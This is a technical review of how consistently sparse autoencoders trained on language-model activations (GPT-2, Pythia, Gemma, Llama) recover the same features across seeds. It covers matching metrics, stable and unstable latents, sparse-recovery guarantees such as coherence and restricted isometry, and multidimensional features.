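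Latent 7 in one run has no connection with latent 7 in another, so researchers first have to pair them up. They usually compare decoder directions by cosine similarity. One rule pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other run, so several latents can have the same partner. Another uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. If latent $i$ has direction $w_i$ and its partner has direction $w'_{\pi(i)}$, two common scores for a dictionary of $h$ latents are

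$$\text{mean similarity} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h} |\cos(w_i, w'_{\pi(i)})|, \qquad \text{shared fraction} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } \cos \ge 0.7}{h}.$$

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a strict version of the shared fraction. They made one assignment from the encoder weights and another from the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of them, and two with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42%.

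Song, Muhamed and colleagues are more optimistic. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), they report a mean similarity of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and conclude that high consistency is achievable.

A mean similarity of 0.80 can correspond to very different shared fractions. If every pair had a similarity of 0.80, all the latents would count as shared. If a third of the pairs were identical and the rest fell just below the 0.7 threshold, the mean would still be about 0.80, but only 33% of the latents would count as shared. Requiring the encoder weights to match as well can lower the shared fraction further without changing the mean.

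The mean similarity would also be above zero for random directions. Among 16,384 random directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions, the nearest one to a given latent typically has a similarity of about 0.15. Chance matters far more in the small experiment Song and colleagues use to validate their score, which plants 16 features in eight dimensions. Two sets of 16 random directions in that space already have a mean matched similarity of roughly 0.6. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true features, well above chance, but ReLU SAEs scored 0.63, about what random directions would get.

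The two studies differ in setup as well as in score. Song and colleagues used smaller dictionaries (16,384 latents), took activations from a different place in the model, and chose the settings that gave the highest mean similarity. About 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so their runs may really have agreed more.

The proportion of features that training runs share depends heavily on the measure used. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports several scores for the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits with three seeds. The average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in another run was 0.48, and 48% of latents had a neighbour with similarity above 0.7. By Paulo and Belrose's definition, only 1.7% were shared.

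The threshold has a large effect too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two SAEs on the open model Qwen3-8B that differed in the amount of training data. The shared fraction was 73% with a threshold of 0.3, 49% with 0.5 and 18% with 0.7. By contrast, Paulo and Belrose found that nearest neighbours and one-to-one assignment gave almost the same result.

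Some evidence supports a threshold well above 0.5. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both latents in a pair and rate how similar the descriptions were from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. But as with dictionaries of different sizes, a match at 0.7 doesn't rule out mixing.

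Barez and colleagues write that often fewer than 50% of features stay the same across seeds, and they recommend reporting stability alongside reconstruction loss. Reporting stability would help, but a stability percentage means little without the rule used to match features and the threshold for counting a match.

### How often each latent comes back

With only two runs, nobody can tell whether an unmatched latent is one that almost never recurs or one that happened to be missing once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 64, and saw the same billion tokens in the same order. For each latent in one run, they computed

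$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a latent whose similarity to latent } i \text{ is at least } 0.7}{95}.$$

They call a latent stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable, and the average $\hat p_i$ was about 0.75. The other 38% fell in between, many just below the cutoff for stable.

Paulo and Belrose found a larger unmatched group, with about 35% of latents appearing in only one of nine runs on Pythia-160M. Their stricter definition probably accounts for part of the difference. The share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

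In GPT-2, unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Automatic explanations of unstable latents were more often about spelling. The word "substring", as in "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", appeared in 39% of explanations of unstable latents and 11% of explanations of stable ones. The word "phrase", as in "the phrase 'no longer'", appeared in 4% of explanations of unstable latents and 32% of explanations of stable ones.

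Rare latents were also less consistent in Song and colleagues' runs, with an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common. But frequency alone is a poor predictor of whether an individual latent will recur. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used only statistics from a single run to predict which latents of a Pythia-70M SAE would recur. Given one stable and one unstable latent, frequency alone identified the stable one 61% of the time, compared with 87% for six statistics together.

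An unmatched latent can also have a clear meaning. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Using that description, a language model could tell with 86.5% accuracy whether the latent was active on a text. Yet the latent's similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10.

To test how much unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of latents to zero. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents activate less often. At the average frequencies, four unstable latents activate a total of 0.72 times per 100 tokens, compared with 0.44 times for one stable latent. Removing unstable latents changed the explained variance only slightly and had a modest effect on the model's next-token predictions, while removing stable latents did much more harm. Frequency therefore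 can't explain the difference, but activation strength might, because stable latents more often had very high values.

The small effect may also help explain why these latents are unstable. If a latent hardly changes the reconstruction error, the training objective barely favors one direction for it over another, so the random initialization can determine which direction it learns.

### The shared-subspace explanation

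Two runs could also represent the same part of activation space with different axes. In a plane, for example, one run might learn two perpendicular directions and another run the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. No latent in one run would closely match a latent in the other, but both pairs would span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues propose that much of the seed dependence arises this way.

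They first measured how many dimensions the latents occupy, using the effective rank. This is computed from the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the matrix of latent directions:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\Big), \qquad q_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

The effective rank of a set of directions equals $r$ if they are spread evenly over $r$ dimensions. For groups of equal size, unstable latents had an effective rank of 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and stable latents about 80%. The main dimensions of one run's unstable latents captured the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as those of the original run. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one run worked about equally well on another.

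Unstable latents fall in a similar region in every run, so they are not random directions. But the region is large, with an effective rank of 450 to 500 dimensions, or 59–65% of the space. We should also expect some overlap between any directions fitted to the same activations, because they all favour the dimensions with the most variance. Comparing unstable latents with directions fitted only to the activations' variances and correlations would show how much of the overlap is specific to unstable latents.

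Next, they tested whether a shared subspace can cause instability, using planted features in 32 dimensions. Of 100 features, 80 had directions in general position and 20 had directions in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, all with value 1. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 features in general position in nearly every run. The latents for the 20 features in the plane had a $\hat p_i$ of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly.

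These 20 features violate the spark condition, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. So the experiment shows that SAEs can become unstable when the sparse-coding guarantee fails.

It is less clear that rotation within the plane is the cause. Four latents spaced 90 degrees apart in the plane would match every direction in it with a similarity of at least 0.7, since no direction would be more than 45 degrees from the nearest latent. If the runs had differed only in how the SAEs spread their latents around the plane, almost every latent would have had a match. A $\hat p_i$ of 0.25 suggests that many latents pointed partly out of the plane, and so mixed in something else.

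The SAE also missed information about the 20 directions that was still in the activations, even though the spark condition failed. Gerasimov and colleagues took the activations on which exactly one unstable latent was active and subtracted the contributions of all the other latents. The remainders clustered around the true directions, and replacing the unstable latents with the cluster centres substantially improved the match with those directions. This method only works on planted data, because it requires knowing how many features lie in the plane.

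Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. The plane spans 2 of 32 dimensions, or 6%, far below 59–65%. Other structures, such as features that curve through several dimensions, could also let runs learn different directions.

Lim and colleagues measured how crowded a latent's surroundings are by its average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents recurred more often, and crowding was the best single predictor of stability. This at first seems to contradict the explanation. Lim and colleagues had expected crowded latents to be less stable, because a crowded region should leave more freedom to rotate.

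Latents in crowded regions are unlikely to match simply because they have more chances of a near match. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other run's dictionary, which keeps its crowding but destroys any correspondence, no pair reached 0.7. The pairs that matched in the real dictionaries were also active on the same tokens, most consistently in the most crowded regions.

These checks concern stable latents, so unstable latents from different runs could still be different axes for the same subspace. Isolated latents may be unstable simply because training has hardly moved them from their random starting directions, which have no close neighbours and differ in every run. Lim and colleagues similarly suggest that isolated latents may be artefacts of the random start.

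### Longer training and more data

Most unstable latents remain after longer training, so too little training can't be their only cause. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share was still rising slowly at 10 billion tokens. Longer training therefore mainly moves latents from the middle of the range towards the stable end.

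Agreement between runs can be much lower after short training than after long training. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. After a billion tokens, about 64% of latents had a match in both of the other runs with a $k$ of 64, and 56% with a $k$ of 128. Jedryszek and Crook used the same layer, with larger dictionaries and values of $k$ from 40 to 320, and found that fewer than 10% of latents had a match above 0.7. Training length may explain much of the difference. Among latents in Lim and colleagues' SAEs that matched in both of the other runs or in neither, the share that matched in both was 15% after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

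With a $k$ of 256, only 3% of Lim and colleagues' latents were stable even after a billion tokens. This is partly because most latents were hardly ever active, but even among the active ones, only about 16% were stable.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data directly by training SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and comparing each with a reference SAE trained with the same settings on 500 million tokens. The table gives their results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" is the share of latents that the encoder and decoder assignments matched to the same latent in the reference SAE.

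| SAE | Training tokens | Same partner | Shared (both similarities at least 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The SAEs trained on 5 million tokens already preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as the reference. A researcher who relied on this measure alone would have stopped training when only 2% of the BatchTopK latents had reached the directions they would end up with after more data.

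The high figures for "same partner" may come from the starting weights and not from learning. Ghosh and colleagues describe three example pairs, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). With separate random starts and tens of thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely to happen by chance, so the SAEs probably began with the same weights. One of these two pairs has a similarity below 0.2 and two different meanings, as we'd expect if its latents started out the same and diverged during training. If the SAEs did share starting weights, the experiment measures how much the data changes a dictionary, and SAEs trained from different seeds might agree less.

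### Disagreement when a unique answer exists

Paulo and Belrose fairly conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of activations and not a universal list of the model's features. But they attribute the disagreement between runs to the SAE's loss function, which has many local minima where training can stop. In the conference version, Paulo and Belrose (2026) add that the TopK rule makes the problem worse, because a tiny change in an activation can switch a latent on or off. If they are right about the cause, the result is evidence more about SAE training than about the activations.

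A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues supports the same point. SAEs trained on all the data and on a random part of it will converge to the same directions if they have the same objective, the random part represents the data well enough, training approaches the best solution, and that solution is unique. As with failed recovery, disagreement alone doesn't show which assumption is false, and there may also be too little data.

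Experiments with planted features show that two runs can learn different latents even when the data is unambiguous. Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 features. The best-matching latents had a mean similarity of 0.95 with the true features, but two runs had a mean similarity of only 0.77 with each other. Both runs recovered the features closely, and the difference between them came from the spare latents. A language model's SAE could have spare latents for common features and too few for rare ones, so a low score for the whole dictionary doesn't show which latents are unreliable.

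Merging runs can remove much of the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several GPT-2 SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief training on about 2 million more tokens, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't require the unstable latents that a single run produces.

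However, some of the selected latents became less stable during further training. If training getting stuck were the only problem, a dictionary that started with stable latents should have kept them. The drift suggests that the objective itself slightly favours some less stable directions.

### Agreement on the wrong directions

Two runs can also agree because they make the same mistake. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) planted 100 features in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time and some much more common than others. The feature directions were random, so they almost certainly meet the spark condition. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary TopK SAEs with ordered SAEs, which extend the Matryoshka design by training the first latent alone, then the first two together, then the first three, and so on.

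| SAE | Similarity between runs | Similarity to true features | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.026 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.007 |

The ordinary SAEs agreed with each other (similarity 0.57) more than with the true features (0.48), which means that the runs tended to err in the same direction. If two latents each had a similarity of 0.48 with the true direction and their errors were unrelated, their similarity with each other would be about 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.23. Even if the runs recovered some features perfectly and others not at all, unrelated errors would leave them agreeing with each other only about as well as with the true features.

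Independent errors would give the ordered SAEs 0.81 × 0.81, or 0.66. Their lower reconstruction error shows that the ordinary SAEs had not reached the best solution, so the data did not cause the ordinary SAEs' worse results. The ordered SAEs' advantage is less clear on real activations. On Gemma-2-2B, their first latents were more consistent than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but their average consistency over the whole dictionary was lower.

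SAEs trained on real language models show a similar tension between stability and accuracy. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
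| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most stable and the least accurate, possibly because the L1 penalty pushes every run towards the same compromise, such as merging two features that are usually active together into one latent. But its lower accuracy doesn't prove that its directions are wrong, because shrinkage reduces explained variance even when every direction is right.

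In the TopK rows, stability improves as $k$ falls, and Paulo and Belrose found the same on Pythia-160M. Too low an L0 can make latents mix features, so a researcher who chose $k$ to maximise stability might pick the value with the most mixing. Stability and accuracy don't always conflict, though. The second JumpReLU SAE explains as much variance as the TopK SAE with a $k$ of 80 and has a third as many unstable latents.

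Song and colleagues found the reverse ranking, with TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU ones. Many latents in their ReLU SAEs were almost never active and seldom matched, which lowered the average. So even the ranking of designs can depend on how a score treats nearly inactive latents.

Jedryszek and Crook's main result is that penalizing the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M raised the fraction of active latents shared between training runs from under 2% to about 35%. But with a $k$ of 40, the penalty also reduced the number of active latents from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents therefore rose only from at most about 330 to about 600, much less than the percentages suggest. They suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features.

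Two training runs can agree because they started from the same random initialization. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection began from the same seed. They warn that an earlier study, which matched Gemma Scope latents between neighbouring layers, probably depends on this shared seed for its positive results. In most comparisons between seeds, the runs also use the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues note probably makes latents easier to match.

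Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights to check whether the method would produce agreement on any activations. Across a wide range of thresholds, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable, although automatic explanations could still score highly. The agreement on the trained model therefore doesn't come from the SAE's design and the transformer's architecture alone. This is better evidence than readable explanations, but the test would miss a bias that appears only with trained activations, such as a tendency to merge features that occur together.

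The collapse also doesn't prove that the random model's activations lack a unique set of features. Latents in random models mostly respond to particular tokens, and GPT-2's vocabulary has about three times as many tokens (50,257) as the SAE has latents. Each run may therefore have represented a different subset of tokens, even if every token had a well-defined direction. Repeating the control with more latents than vocabulary tokens would test this.

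## Are the feature directions far enough apart?

The spark condition requires any $2k$ feature directions to be linearly independent, but this is not enough for reliable recovery when activations are noisy. If a weighted sum of these directions nearly cancels out, two very different codes can fit the same activation almost equally well. Nobody can check every group of directions, because a dictionary of 4,096 contains about $10^{170}$ groups of 80, the size to check when 40 features are active. Mathematicians therefore rely on conditions that are easier to compute or prove.

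### What coherence can guarantee

The simplest condition uses the coherence $\mu$, which is the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. An activation with $k$ active features has a unique code with at most $k$ features if

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

In *Superposition Without Interference*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) prove that if $(2k-1)\mu$ is below 1, no weighted sum of any $2k$ directions of length 1 can be zero unless all the weights are zero. Their short proof uses the matrix of the directions' cosines, where every diagonal entry is 1 and the absolute values of the other entries in a row add up to at most $(2k-1)\mu$. In *Greed is Good*, Tropp (2004) shows that orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) finds the code under the same condition. OMP is a simple algorithm that adds the best-matching direction, refits all the values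 and repeats.

However, $m$ directions in $n$ dimensions cannot all be far apart. Their coherence is at least

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}}.$$

For 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.033, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active features. Covering 40 would require a coherence below 1/79, which is possible for at most 875 directions. If the 4,096 directions are random, the closest pair typically has a cosine of about 0.19, which limits the guarantee to three active features. An SAE with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 40 on a 768-dimensional model therefore fails the condition however it is trained, and the failure isn't specific to language models.

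Coherence also depends only on the closest pair, so Tropp calls it "a blunt instrument". One opposite-facing pair of dense latents can bring $\mu$ close to 1, and the guarantee then covers only one active feature. Tropp's sharper measure adds up the absolute cosines between one direction and the several directions closest to it. For 40 active features, two such sums, covering 79 cosines, must total less than 1. Random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.029, so even 79 average cosines total 2.3, which is above the limit.

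These guarantees cover every possible combination of features, including the worst. For randomly chosen codes, *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015) describes a result that often allows many more active features, but only in larger spaces. With 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, its formula guarantees a nonzero chance of success only up to $k = 13$ active features, even at the smallest possible coherence.

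### The restricted isometry property

A less pessimistic condition looks at whole groups of directions. Let $A_T$ be the part of the dictionary that contains the directions in group $T$. The restricted isometry constant $\delta_s$ is the smallest number for which

$$(1-\delta_s)\lVert c\rVert^2 \le \lVert A_T c\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta_s)\lVert c\rVert^2$$

holds for every group of at most $s$ directions and every list of values $c$. If $\delta_s$ is small, an activation has nearly the same length as its code, as it would if the directions were perpendicular. If $\delta_{2k}$ is below 1, no $2k$ directions can cancel, so codes with $k$ active features are unique.

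Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, prove that minimising the L1 norm also recovers the code from noisy data if $\delta_{3k} + 3\delta_{4k} < 2$. When $\delta_{4k}$ is 0.2, for example, the error in the code is at most about 8.8 times the noise. For random directions, the number of active features this condition allows grows almost in proportion to the number of dimensions, while the number allowed by coherence guarantees grows only with the square root of the number of dimensions.

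Even this condition is too strict at the sizes researchers use for SAEs. A typical group of 160 random directions in 768 dimensions can increase a code's squared length by a factor of about $(1+\sqrt{160/768})^2 = 2.12$. So $\delta_{160}$ is at least 1.12, and random directions fail the condition for $k = 40$. But any 80 of them are linearly independent, so exact codes with 40 active features are unique.

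### Checking only the combinations that occur

A dictionary can contain nearly identical directions without causing trouble on every activation. Schnass (2026), in *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary*, studies supports in which features switch on independently, except that two features can't both be active if their cosine is above a chosen limit. Such supports almost always nearly preserve lengths if the average number of active features is at most roughly proportional to $n/\log m$. The theorem guarantees nothing useful for 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions because its constants are too large, but it shows why similar directions matter less if they are rarely active together.

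In SAEs, however, similar latents tend to coincide often, as *The Geometry of Concepts* found.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes a different arrangement, in which directions at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular but those at the same level may overlap. For example, "punctuation" would be perpendicular to "comma", while "comma" and "semicolon" could be similar. The paper uses the Matching Pursuit SAE, which favours such codes because it selects latents one at a time. In tests on vision models, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that this design learned dictionaries with more overlap between directions, but that the latents it selected for each input overlapped little. The selection rule avoids choosing two similar latents, so this result reflects the method at least as much as the activations.

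Features that are never active together can still be confused. If the directions for "comma" and "semicolon" have a cosine of 0.99, an SAE can represent a comma with the semicolon latent and lose only 2% of the squared length. Uniqueness therefore depends on the directions in the union of two supports, since either support might explain the activation.

How similar two directions can be also depends on the training objective. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a condition that the best dictionary under an L1 penalty must satisfy. Two features with very similar directions can be stable if they are sometimes both inactive. If at least one is always active, a mixture of the two can score better on the objective, because the features explain much of the same data and merging them loses little.

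### Stable directions with unstable codes

Researchers usually measure agreement between training runs by comparing the learned directions. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove that two SAEs can have identical dictionaries and equal reconstruction error but activate different latents.

Their construction works even in two dimensions. For example, the directions could be two perpendicular ones, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two tilted ones along (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), all scaled to length 1. The activation (3, 3) is then 3 times the sum of the perpendicular directions, and also about 2.24 times the sum of the tilted ones. Both codes use two latents and reconstruct the activation exactly, so a TopK objective scores them equally. An L1 penalty is lower for the tilted pair, because its latent values add up to less.

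The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that language models lead SAEs to learn them. In the general proof, all the directions lie in a space of only $k$ dimensions. For the SAE sizes above, that would put 4,096 directions in 40 of the 768 dimensions. The proof also allows latents to be negative. If they can only be positive, the tilted pair in the example can represent only activations that lie between its two directions, so fewer activations are ambiguous.

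To rule out this kind of ambiguity, the researchers apply the restricted isometry condition only to supports that occur. They take the union of the supports of two randomly drawn activations and require the directions in that union to satisfy the inequality with some $\delta$ below 1. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property. A typical group of 80 random directions in 768 dimensions satisfies the inequality with a $\delta$ of about 0.75.

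They prove that two SAEs that satisfy this condition nearly agree on both directions and codes if their supports are varied enough and their reconstruction errors are small enough. For each support, the values must also vary in all $k$ dimensions. They replaced their original version of this last requirement after finding it too weak while checking the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The theorem does not show that either SAE recovers the true features.

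With $k = 40$ and the most favourable values for everything else, the theorem requires the reconstruction error on every activation to be below about 0.7% of the activation's length. The researchers' ordinary TopK SAE on Pythia-160M had an average squared error of 0.166 on activations of length 1, which corresponds to an error of about 41% of the length. We therefore cannot use the theorem to determine whether two such SAEs should agree, even if their directions are far enough apart.

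### How much the directions overlap in Pythia

The researchers measure overlap within a set $S$ of latents using the matrix $G$ of cosines between their directions. The score is

$$R(S) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(G^2)}{|S|} - 1 = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \ne j} \cos^2(w_i, w_j),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of latents and $w_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. Perpendicular directions score 0. Instead of combining two supports, they used the 80 latents with the largest encoder outputs, in size, for a single activation. They expected this to pick out the most troublesome combinations.

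Random directions provide a baseline for the score. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/768. Each of 80 latents has 79 others, so random directions score 79/768, or about 0.10. Choosing the 80 random directions that best match an unrelated activation raises the score only slightly, to about 0.11. The TopK SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.183, so its latents overlap more than random directions do, but their typical cosine (the root mean square) is only 0.048, compared with 0.036 for random directions.

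A score of 0.183 could have several causes. Every latent might have a component of about 0.18 along one shared direction, or about three of the 3,160 pairs might be near-duplicates while the rest looked random. Near-duplicates would be much more harmful because they make it hard to tell which latent should be active. The score cannot distinguish these cases because it is an average, while the theorem depends on the worst combination. A single pair of identical directions violates the condition completely but adds only 2/80, or 0.025, to the score. An SAE can therefore score close to the random baseline and still fail the condition.

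Latent directions also don't show how far apart the features are. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, adding a penalty for overlap between the latents' directions. Overlap was highest without the penalty and fell as the penalty grew, while the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems did not drop. They conclude that latents do not become nearly perpendicular by themselves. But they also fine-tuned the language model around each SAE, so the activations could change to fit the new directions.

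### Separating the dictionary from the encoder

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello trained SAEs on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, using 4,096 latents, a $k$ of 40 and 512 million tokens. Besides the ordinary TopK SAE, they tested three designs, each adding one change to the last:

- **AbsTopK** keeps the 40 largest encoder outputs by size, whether positive or negative, so one latent can replace an opposite-facing pair.
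- **iSAE** adds a training penalty on the overlap score.
- **iSAE-ME** replaces the one-step encoder with five steps. Each step uses the previous code to correct the next, which can remove interference between overlapping latents.

They matched latents between seeds by direction and then compared the codes. Support agreement is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. They also ran OMP with each learned dictionary and compared the resulting supports. If the OMP supports agree across two dictionaries but the supports from the SAEs' own encoders do not, the encoders are the source of the disagreement.

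The table also includes a synthetic test with 4,096 planted features. Their directions were random, and exactly 40 features were active at a time, with positive or negative values.

| Data | SAE | Squared error | Overlap score | Direction agreement | Support agreement | Support agreement with OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
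| | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
| Planted features | TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

For the ordinary TopK SAE on Pythia, a support agreement of 0.398 means two runs share about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical token. This is far above chance, but much lower than the direction agreement of 0.813 might suggest. An average of 0.813 can include many latents with no real counterpart in the other run, and those latents lower support agreement too, so the gap doesn't prove that stable directions have unstable codes. A cleaner test would compare codes using only latents whose directions match almost exactly.

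AbsTopK raised the number of shared latents to about 31 of 40. The difference between two runs' codes also fell from 49% to 21% of the codes' average length, so the latents that still differed between runs were probably mostly weak. But the overlap score stayed at 0.183, so greater separation between directions does not explain the improvement.

The overlap penalty increased separation, bringing the score close to the random baseline. With OMP, support agreement rose from 0.398 to 0.472, which suggests that less overlap makes codes easier to reproduce. But with the SAE's own encoder, agreement fell from 0.631 to 0.526. On DINOv2, a vision model, the same penalty raised the encoder's agreement from 0.524 to 0.585, so the penalty's effect depends on the activations.

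A penalty can also separate directions that should overlap. In a second synthetic test, the researchers drew the planted directions from clusters, so some were similar. AbsTopK and iSAE-ME both had overlap scores of about 0.23, while iSAE scored 0.095, slightly below the baseline for random directions. iSAE-ME had by far the lowest reconstruction error, so 0.23 is probably closer to the truth. Runs of iSAE-ME still agreed well, scoring 0.932 for directions and 0.873 for supports. Runs can therefore agree even when the average overlap is greater than Pythia's, if the activations fit the sparse linear model.

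### Why the better encoder did not help on Pythia

On the planted random features, AbsTopK's low support agreement clearly came from its encoder, since it scored 0.487 while OMP reached 0.914 with the same dictionaries. The five-step encoder removed this gap and made the SAE almost perfectly stable. Yet the encoder's error, about 3% of the activation's length, was still several times the theorem's limit, and 40 active features is far more than coherence guarantees cover for random directions. Failing to meet either guarantee's conditions is therefore weak evidence that runs will disagree. The ordinary TopK SAE had a further disadvantage in this test because it had only one latent for each two-signed feature.

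On Pythia, OMP gave lower agreement than the SAE's own encoder in every design. This does not show that the encoders were good, because OMP has no guarantee at this sparsity. Its early choices also affect all the later ones, so small differences between two dictionaries can lead to very different supports. OMP is a useful check when it succeeds, as it did on the planted features, but its failure on Pythia does not show why agreement was low.

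The five-step encoder also gave the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia, but its directions and supports agreed less between runs than those of the ordinary TopK SAE. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello attribute the remaining instability mainly to optimisation. They argue that the encoder is expressive enough, since it reconstructs well, but that training reaches different solutions in different runs. They also suggest that 4,096 latents may be too few to represent the activations.

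The results fit the optimisation explanation but don't establish it. The same design trained almost perfectly on planted features, but those features were equally common, switched on without hierarchy, and exactly matched the SAE's dictionary size and L0. Pythia's features may meet none of these conditions. For example, if an L0 of 40 is too low for Pythia, the objective itself favours mixtures of features. A more flexible encoder might then use these mixtures better, improving reconstruction without making the directions more accurate.

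One could test the optimisation explanation by starting new runs from slightly altered copies of an existing solution. If they returned to the same dictionary and reached a lower loss than runs from random starts, poor optimisation would be the likely cause of the disagreement. If many different dictionaries reached equally low losses, better optimisation alone would not make the runs agree. Standard benchmarks are unlikely to settle the question, because the four designs had almost identical sparse-probing accuracy on Pythia (0.906 to 0.909) despite large differences in support agreement.

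## Is each feature a single direction?

The linear model gives every feature one direction and one number. Some properties fit this badly. The days of the week form a cycle, so a number that rises steadily from Monday to Sunday would put those two adjacent days farthest apart. A language model could instead arrange the days in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

A circle meets the linearity condition, because every point on it is a weighted sum of two fixed directions, but it conflicts with other conditions. The two weights are almost always both non-zero, so their supports don't vary enough to separate them. The weights are also dependent, because their squares always add up to the same total.

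### When a feature cannot be divided

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a $d$-dimensional feature as a function that assigns $d$ numbers to each input on which the feature is active. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift of these numbers produces two parts, $a$ and $b$, that satisfy at least one of two conditions:

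- **Separable:** the parts are independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- **Mixture:** the points fall into two groups that do not overlap, and $b$ is zero throughout one of them. Dog breeds are an example if each breed has its own direction, because a dog has only one breed.

A feature that meets neither condition is irreducible. Real data never meet the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each:

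$$S = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad M_\varepsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big).$$

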